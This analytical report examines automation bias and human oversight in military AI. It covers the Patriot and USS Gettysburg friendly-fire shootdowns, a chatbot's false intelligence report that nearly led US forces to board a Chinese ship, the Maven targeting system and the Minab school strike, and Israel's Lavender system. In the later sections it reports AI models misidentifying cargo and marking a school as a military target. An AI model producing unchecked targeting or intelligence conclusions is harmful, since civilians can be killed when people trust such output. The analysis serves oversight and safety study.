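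In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) studied "cognitive surrender," or adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Many could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

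*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), a newspaper opinion piece that applies the study to war, reports that people followed the AI's wrong answers about three quarters of the time. Having the AI also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a wrong answer instead of overriding it. When the odds are already high, tripling them raises the share of people who follow by much less than a factor of three. For example, if the odds rose from 3:1 to 9:1, that share would rise from 75% to 90%, and the share who override the AI, on whom a safeguard depends, would fall from 25% to 10%.

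The participants were not soldiers, the puzzles were chosen to trick people, and the chatbot was wrong far more often than a commander would tolerate. A trained analyst who has seen a system fail might be more careful than the participants were. But an analyst in a targeting cell may also have less time, and may not find out for weeks whether an answer was right.

### What soldiers say they would accept

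The US Army has asked soldiers how sure an AI would need to be before they acted on its output. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, collected at exercises and online through four separate questionnaires. Only 22 people answered the main questionnaire on confidence, and another ten answered a pilot version that varied the rules of engagement.

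The 22 soldiers said how much confidence they would require for three kinds of target (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different stages of the kill chain. They wanted at least 60%, and the average was 70–80%. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about these thresholds because so few people answered.

Soldiers were much stricter in their free-text answers. They wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some asked for 100%, with no chance of friendly fire. These answers are hard to reconcile with the lower figures, because if an AI's reported confidence is well calibrated, one in four of the identifications it reports with 75% confidence will be wrong. The lower figures may reflect early stages of the kill chain, where a mistake can still be corrected. Or soldiers may not read a confidence score as an error rate, which would be important to know before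 putting such scores on a weapon's display.

Soldiers expected autonomous weapons to reduce their workload, but also thought they would need to stay close to the weapons and watch them more carefully. In the conference slides *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, Mezzacappa (2025) quotes one respondent who wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me," and lists frequent requests for simple, reliable equipment, emergency stops, and displays of the system's status.

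These answers are useful for deciding what to build and test, but they are poor predictions of behaviour because most of the questions were hypothetical. A soldier who demands 80% confidence on a questionnaire might accept 60% under fire, or refuse 95% from a system that failed the day before.

### Better averages and better divisions of work

The experiments give good reason to think that AI help often improves average performance. The laboratory studies routinely find this, and the DASH trials, despite their weaknesses, suggest that AI help also makes people faster. Average performance can improve even when people seriously over-rely on the AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot's right answers raised accuracy more than its wrong answers lowered it, so on those figures it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time.

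But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If the mistakes people make when the chatbot is wrong were ten times as harmful as their other mistakes, the chatbot would have to be right about 86% of the time to do more good than harm. A force that measures only average performance could therefore adopt a tool that improves most decisions but makes the worst outcomes more common.

How people and software divide the work can change the balance. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, tested this in a study partly funded by Canada's Department of National Defence. A classifier labels objects on a radar screen as hostile or not, and refers some of them to an operator for a fresh decision. In their model the operator does not see the classifier's view, so there is nothing to anchor on. The classifier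 chooses what to refer by calculating an index for each object:

Referral index = expected cost if the classifier decides − expected cost if the operator decides

The second cost rises with the number of objects the operator already has to judge. In the paper's numerical illustration, a false alarm costs 8, a missed hostile object costs 12 and each referral costs 0.5. Suppose the classifier assigns a 40% chance that an aircraft is hostile. Either label then has an expected cost of 4.8. If an operator with time to spare is wrong one time in ten, referral costs 1.46 on average, a saving of 3.34. If an overloaded operator is wrong four times in ten, referral costs 4.34 and saves only 0.46. For an aircraft with a 5% chance of being hostile, the classifier's expected cost is 0.6, and referral even to the unhurried operator would raise it.

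Kaza and colleagues first measured how people's accuracy changed with the number of tasks, then compared two ways of choosing referrals. One used the index, while the other considered how good the classifier and the operator generally were but ignored what the classifier had observed about each object. The index produced significantly better results. The task was simple, with two categories and a decision rule given to participants, so the size of the gain might not carry over to a real air-defence centre.

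The result still supports part of CDAO's case, because a change in function allocation improved the combined performance of people and software. It does not show that such changes matter more as software takes over more of the work. Testing that would require varying both the amount of automation and the quality of the human side of the design in the same experiment, which none of these did.

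## What did automated air defence show?

Operational records show what trained crews did with live weapons, although they isolate single factors no better than these experiments do. Air and missile defence has the longest record, because a missile can arrive faster than people can work out how to stop it. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, treats machine help against incoming missiles as generally accepted to be necessary. The US Army's Patriot system, in service since 1984, is unusually well documented, partly because its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen.

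### What Patriot does and what it leaves to the crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. The radar detects an object, and a computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees these classifications as icons on a screen. The crew must judge whether each classification fits what they know from other sources and whether the rules of engagement allow them to fire.

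John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). The paper describes two operating modes for Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. If a confused crew does nothing, a real missile may get through in semi-automatic mode, and the system may shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

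Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would matter little. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning bombers. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement under way. The Army therefore told units in its first guidance not to use the mode.

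In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles too quickly for people to take part in each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. In Hawley's view, this apparent success made the Army complacent, and it came to rely too much on Patriot's automatic mode.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. As the pilot began to descend, the jet's flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

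The missile crew's equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's path was changing. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have been hard to justify. Their instructors had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training had covered generic threats, rather than the weapons Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm. The software's criteria were similarly broad, since its designers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide.

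The jet could have identified itself in two ways, and neither worked. Its encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

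The board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the planning of aircraft routes. US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributes the misidentification only to the failed transponder. In a statement to Parliament on the same day, the British minister Caplin (2004) also blamed Patriot's classification criteria and rules of engagement.

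### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before it engaged anything else. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile. The command centre ordered two missiles launched, and the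 jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at the command centre gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

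The two accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire, and Central Command's published summary does not explain why the operators were fooled. If Hawley is right, the new touchpoint failed because the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, what returning the launchers to ready would do. Adding a touchpoint therefore helps only if operators understand it and remember it under pressure. A design that required a separate order to fire once the launchers were ready would have kept the second check that commanders wanted.

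The main weakness in Central Command's account is different. If the same interference or software flaw misled both batteries, their agreement increased confidence without adding much information.

The official response to the crew was also less clear than in the Tornado case. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, without details, that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley thought unfair and a product of hindsight. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts could be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

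### How much trust had Patriot earned?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Department of Defense advisory committee, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. US crews also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes.

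Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. Even a very low error rate can produce as many false alarms as real ones when friendly flights greatly outnumber enemy missiles, and here there were about 4,600 friendly flights for every missile. If the software misclassified one friendly flight in 4,600 as a missile, it would raise about nine false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that believed every alarm would be wrong half the time. In a war with ten friendly flights per missile, the same software would raise only one false alarm for every 460 real missiles.

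How much a crew should trust the system therefore depended on the kind of war as well as the software. The Defense Science Board described the largely automatic protocol as suited to heavy missile attacks and a poor match for Iraq. A crew could hardly have worked out from the icon on the screen that most things in the sky were friendly, so somebody above them had to tell them and change their procedures to match.

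### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory what had gone wrong. Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He worried about their lack of vigilance, the problem Mackworth had studied, and about what he called their absolute trust in automation.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces this trust to decisions made years before the war. He starts with "undisciplined automation", or automating functions without considering the consequences for human performance. Over two decades, upgrades had turned Patriot's crews from operators into monitors, but the system's developers had paid little explicit attention to which tasks were left for people, whether people could do them or how to train them. Bainbridge had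 described the same leftover allocation in industry. The Army started MANPRINT, its programme for avoiding such problems, only after it had fielded Patriot.

Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training and battle procedures did not account for it. Training consisted largely of drills, so a crew could qualify by performing the right steps in order when a symbol appeared, without ever facing an incorrect symbol. The Army's board of inquiry criticised this emphasis on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

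Personnel policy made things worse. After 1991 the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, and it tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' situation-awareness skills atrophy. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

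Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so his account is more than hindsight. A specialist on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But Hawley has an interest in showing that he was right, and he accepts that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

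His argument also seems to explain the organisation's failures better than it explains the decision of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had an unanswered IFF query, almost no view of the wider airspace and a minute to act. A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but it would have had little evidence for overruling the computer. It is easier to blame those who sent the battery into action without its communications equipment or a full set of IFF codes.

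Deveraux argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and choose when to use them. The F/A-18 case, as Hawley describes it, is difficult for this view because people had made all of those choices, yet the officer whose order released the missile did not mean to fire. Hawley says officials considered a long-standing requirement for "positive human control" met even when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

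### Which remedies the Army adopted

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, provided the fastest remedy. After the second shootdown, it took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but it also more or less removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to ask permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

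The Army also made more lasting changes. It accepted that the system could be wrong and added oversight to the decisions that lead to a shot. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question a classification. The Army developed new software to correct many of the faults the war had exposed.

The Army had made little progress on other recommendations by 2017. It had not substantially lengthened training, and most of the changes it made were additions to an old curriculum. It still moved people out of crew positions before they became really proficient, though Hawley regards expertise as one of the basic requirements for using an automated air defence system safely. Crews in software tests continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

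The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control over major system actions, which would require new displays, software and training. Hawley agrees in general but does not want people to approve every shot. In an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, operators who distrust the automation and intervene too often could let some through.

### Aegis and USS Gettysburg

The US Navy's Aegis system connects a warship's radar, computers and weapons. Its crew can set rules in advance for which kinds of track it may engage and under what conditions, which gives them finer control than Patriot's two modes. The Navy also trains and certifies its watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, in "forceful backup". This means speaking up when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake, almost the opposite of what Patriot crews had learned before 2003.

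Aegis ships have still fired on the wrong aircraft. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen and were facing drones and missiles in return.

Several sources of information failed that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which quotes the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours in the evening. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that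 the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch took over as the jets were returning and did not know that the IFF was faulty. Their screens showed the jets as unknown contacts, and observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's crew mistook two Super Hornets approaching the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at each. The first missile destroyed one jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

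The warnings did not stop the second shot. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Even a prompt order might have come too late, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. To be more effective, challenges would have had to come before the first launch.

Unlike the Tornado inquiry, the Navy's investigation, as quoted by Task & Purpose, found that watchstanders across the group had the information and time to prevent the incident. They did not back each other up as their training required, it found. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the incident to a lack of joint training and cohesion. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group.

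Investigators held the captain responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) emphasises the failings of crews and commanders, but investigators also reported that the captain had lost situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited proficiency.

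The Gettysburg incident is weaker evidence of automation bias than the Patriot cases. The investigation treats the shots as the captain's decision, and if the screens showed "unknown", people probably concluded that it meant "enemy missile". The incident is better evidence that a crew with more flexible automation, and formal training in challenging mistakes, can still lose track of the situation. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the incident as more puzzling because the ship had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service.

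### Faulty equipment and faulty integration

All three shootdowns involved technical faults as well as shortcomings in HSI. The table separates the two kinds of cause as far as the published findings allow.

| Aircraft | Technical faults | Causes that better HSI could have removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Failed IFF on the jet; software criteria that were too broad | No cockpit warning of the IFF failure; training without false alarms; missing codes and communications at the battery |
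| F/A-18, 2003 | A false missile track, according to Hawley | An order to get ready that also released the missile; crews taught to trust the system |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | IFF faults, some of them in software; Link 16 failures | A watch unaware of the faults; little practice with the rest of the group; weak backup |

A technical repair alone could have saved the Tornado. The British board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The Defense Science Board found that this type of IFF had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy discovered that an IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, alongside 15 training initiatives.

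IFF equipment sometimes fails, and in both the Tornado and the Gettysburg the people who depended on it did not know that it had. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew would not know to use it if their cockpit showed nothing wrong. Telling people about a fault is HSI work even when the fault is purely electrical. The RAF's commander-in-chief recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check with a controller after each take-off, which would give crews a chance to discover the fault before they needed the equipment.

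These causes can't be given percentage shares of a shootdown, because removing any one of several might have prevented it. The three incidents also don't show that automation made friendly fire more common, because no comparable force fought the same battles by hand. A more manual Patriot might not have shot down the two aircraft in 2003, but it might also have missed one of the nine ballistic missiles, and a single hit on a crowded base could have killed far more than three people.

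## What has gone wrong with AI in intelligence and targeting?

Reports about a Chinese ship, a school in Iran and the war in Gaza suggest that errors can get through intelligence and targeting work, even though they ought to be easier to catch there than in air defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to check its computer's output. Intelligence analysts and target planners usually have hours or days, and several people handle their work before anyone fires. The evidence is weaker than for the air-defence shootdowns, because neither the US nor the Israeli military has published an investigation of these cases and most of the detail comes from unnamed officials and officers who spoke to journalists.

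### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The account rests entirely on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

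According to these sources, the mistake developed in five steps:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot's answer drew on public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and misidentified the cargo.
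3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake, and stopped.

The published accounts differ on the second step. In most, the chatbot combined the two kinds of intelligence, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed both into it. If the chatbot retrieved the intercepts, the analyst may never have read them, whereas an analyst who supplied them had presumably seen them.

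CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The published accounts also don't explain what prompted the closer look. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew about the error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination. The chatbot could instead have misread something ambiguous, such as a valve with both civilian and nuclear uses, which a person might also have misread.

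The third step probably did the most to spread the error. An answer in a chat window looks provisional, and the analyst who asked for it knows where it came from. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes a standard intelligence report as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They had good reason to trust that format when it normally meant that an analyst had weighed the sources and matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, but AI can now produce it without that work.

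Suppose the chatbot's answer was that the cargo "could be consistent with" centrifuge parts. If the formatting step shortened this to "the vessel is carrying centrifuge parts", later readers would not know the claim was uncertain. Even if it preserved every word, they would not know that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion. Writing the report by hand would also have given the analyst another chance to check the claims, since someone who has to name a source for each one may notice that one has none.

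Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the underlying problem predates AI. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always left out how uncertain their data was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

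Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, but not the commanders, who apparently did not know they were relying on a machine. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, so a course on the weaknesses of chatbots would have helped them little. They lacked traceability, the ability to follow a conclusion back to its evidence. If the report had marked which statements came from a chatbot and linked each one to the manifest or intercept behind it, any reader could have checked the evidence on the first day, as officials did just before the boarding.

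This human-factors remedy might well have been enough, because someone found the error once they looked, but it would have to work under pressure. According to The Indian Express, some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI pushes analysts to produce and share information faster. Several sources in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* believe younger analysts are more likely to trust these tools without enough questioning. Software that labels AI-written passages automatically would therefore be safer than a rule that busy analysts must declare them. No display can fix the lack of common rules for checking AI output, which is a policy problem.

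The last check worked, which counts in favour of human review, but one success does not show how often such checks work. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and nobody has published how many there were or how many reached commanders. Errors that nobody caught might never be identified as AI errors.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile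 that Iran does not possess. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the compound by 2017, and had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, and officials involved told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for months. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress called for the findings in July, but the Pentagon had still not released them in late September. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials who described the investigation anonymously.

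In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It said that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body that received it. The finding concerns the duty to verify a target, which applies whether a person or a computer proposed it.

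#### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture that commanders use to choose targets and direct operations. According to Gupta, the Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system sits in the middle of the kill chain, between the intelligence fed into it and the people, such as lawyers and commanders, who review its output. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how each served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review.

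US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners prepared the list beforehand, so that rate doesn't show how long they had to review each target. But making lists faster does not speed up careful review. If a specialist needs half an hour to check whether civilians use a site (an invented figure), 1,000 sites take 500 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had ten members before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts and one afterwards. At that rate, ten people working ten-hour days could have checked 1,000 sites in five days, while one person would have needed 50.

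#### The missed chances

The officials described small failures that accumulated, with no single catastrophic decision. The table lists the main chances to catch the error. It combines the Los Angeles Times account; The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises related reporting; and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a New York Times report about the images.

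| Chance to catch the error | What journalists report | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, in a tool with no link to the database | Why nobody updated the entry, although the building came up for review several times |
| Satellite images | Target planners relied on images about seven years old | Why nobody used newer ones |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | Central Command reviewed its targets before the war | Whether the review included vetting |
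| Civilian-harm review, also optional | Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site | Whether the team would have recognised the school |
| Maven | Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent data | Why they expected this |

The planners' images reportedly dated from early 2019 and did not show the school, yet images from that time should have included the walls of 2017 and the football pitch of 2018. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed signs of a school that nobody recognised. Newer images would have solved the first problem, but recognising the signs required a skilled person with time to look, and such people may have been scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people to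 fill these roles in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

#### Did Maven nominate the school?

No published finding shows that Maven nominated the school. According to people involved in the investigation, the site was already misclassified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and it "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". It is unclear from this account whether the software or a planner recommended it. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic AI model that was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but these reports do not establish that the school was among them. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post not to assume that Maven had nominated the site, because it had probably been on US target lists for years.

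One plausible reading is that people listed the site long before the war and Maven helped move it into the first day's strikes, but nobody has published the records that could confirm this. In NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, former CIA director David Petraeus gives his opinion that a human made the decision with help from AI.

Knowing how the school got onto the target list would matter for assigning blame, but less for preventing a repetition, because a review process with several stages failed to catch the error either way. That fits the warning about human approval that Military Times reported from the September hearing in Congress.

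#### What the staff expected of Maven

The clearest human-factors failure is that some staff wrongly thought Maven would warn them about stale intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for supplying sound data or spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract. The contracts may therefore have assigned responsibility for checking the data without Maven's users knowing it.

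Showing a date beside each target's classification and a plain notice that Maven did not check its inputs would have been an easy improvement, but probably not enough. According to The Decoder, US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If old entries are that common, planners will see age warnings so often that they learn to ignore them, unless they have time to investigate. The analyst's note from 2019 would still have been in a separate tool. The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

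The fault therefore lay at least as much in data, tempo and staffing policy as in how people used Maven. HSI in the broad sense includes staffing, so it could have identified the shortage of reviewers before the war. The Pentagon had built up its civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, so it knew that misidentification was a danger. But the officials also described a decision to leave those teams out of planning, which a better interface could not have reversed.

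#### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Before the change, some users had wrongly assumed that Maven did roughly this. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

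Whether the new functions would have saved the school depends on what data they use. If they had used only the main database, they would have found the same wrong classification. Checking against an independent source would be more useful, and some targeting experts hope for automated comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to examine. The new functions could also make planners less careful, because those who know that the software checks for stale data have more reason not to check themselves. Palantir has not published how many errors the functions miss.

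Recent images may not help much if AI also interprets them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Its researchers asked models to mark military targets on satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, which show a wall separating the school from the compound. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. The tests do not show that any of these models contributed to the strike. They may also exaggerate the problem, because the researchers counted any box that covered the school, which could include a box drawn loosely around the compound. Anthropic acknowledged that the results were unacceptable.

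### Lavender in Gaza

In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for a report on Lavender, a system for identifying suspected Hamas members as bombing targets. According to Keating's summary of the report, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

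The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides accept that something called Lavender existed and that people reviewed targets, but they disagree about how much those people relied on it. No outside body has been able to check the error rate, which also depends on who counts as a member of Hamas.

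If the officers' account is right, about 100 of every 1,000 people Lavender marked were marked by mistake. One officer could review 1,000 people in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 333 hours at 20 minutes each. The shorter review would catch very few of the errors because it would only confirm that the person was male, and men marked by mistake would pass.

On this account, the officers had a touchpoint where they could reject a target, but they had neither the time nor the evidence to find a reason to do so. A display that put the weakest evidence first might have helped in a 20-minute review, but is unlikely to have helped much in 20 seconds. Commanders decide how long a review lasts and whether to use a system that is wrong one time in ten. HSI specialists can estimate how many mistaken targets a short review will let through, but how many a force is prepared to accept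 is a question of policy and law.

A more accurate system would not by itself have prevented civilian deaths either, because those also depend on where, when and with what weapon a force attacks. Even if Lavender identified a fighter correctly, a bomb dropped on his home could still kill his family.

If the Israeli military's description is right, an error in Lavender would matter less, because analysts would compare its entries with other evidence before anyone attacked. But a database that lists a man as a Hamas member can still influence an analyst's judgement by giving them a conclusion to start from, whatever the official procedure requires. Records of how often analysts rejected Lavender's entries would help to settle the dispute, but none are public. If 100 entries in 1,000 were wrong and analysts rejected only ten, they missed at least 90 of the errors. If they rejected 100 or more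 after longer reviews, it would be hard to argue that they were approving entries without checking them.

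## Would more capable or fully autonomous systems make human factors matter less?

In most of the failures described so far, a machine made an error that people did not catch. One response is to build machines that make errors less often. Another is to remove the people. A more pessimistic response is to stop claiming that people can supervise machines this fast. If any of these is right, CDAO's claim about offloading and HSI may hold only for a few years, or only for some systems.

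### The reliability objection

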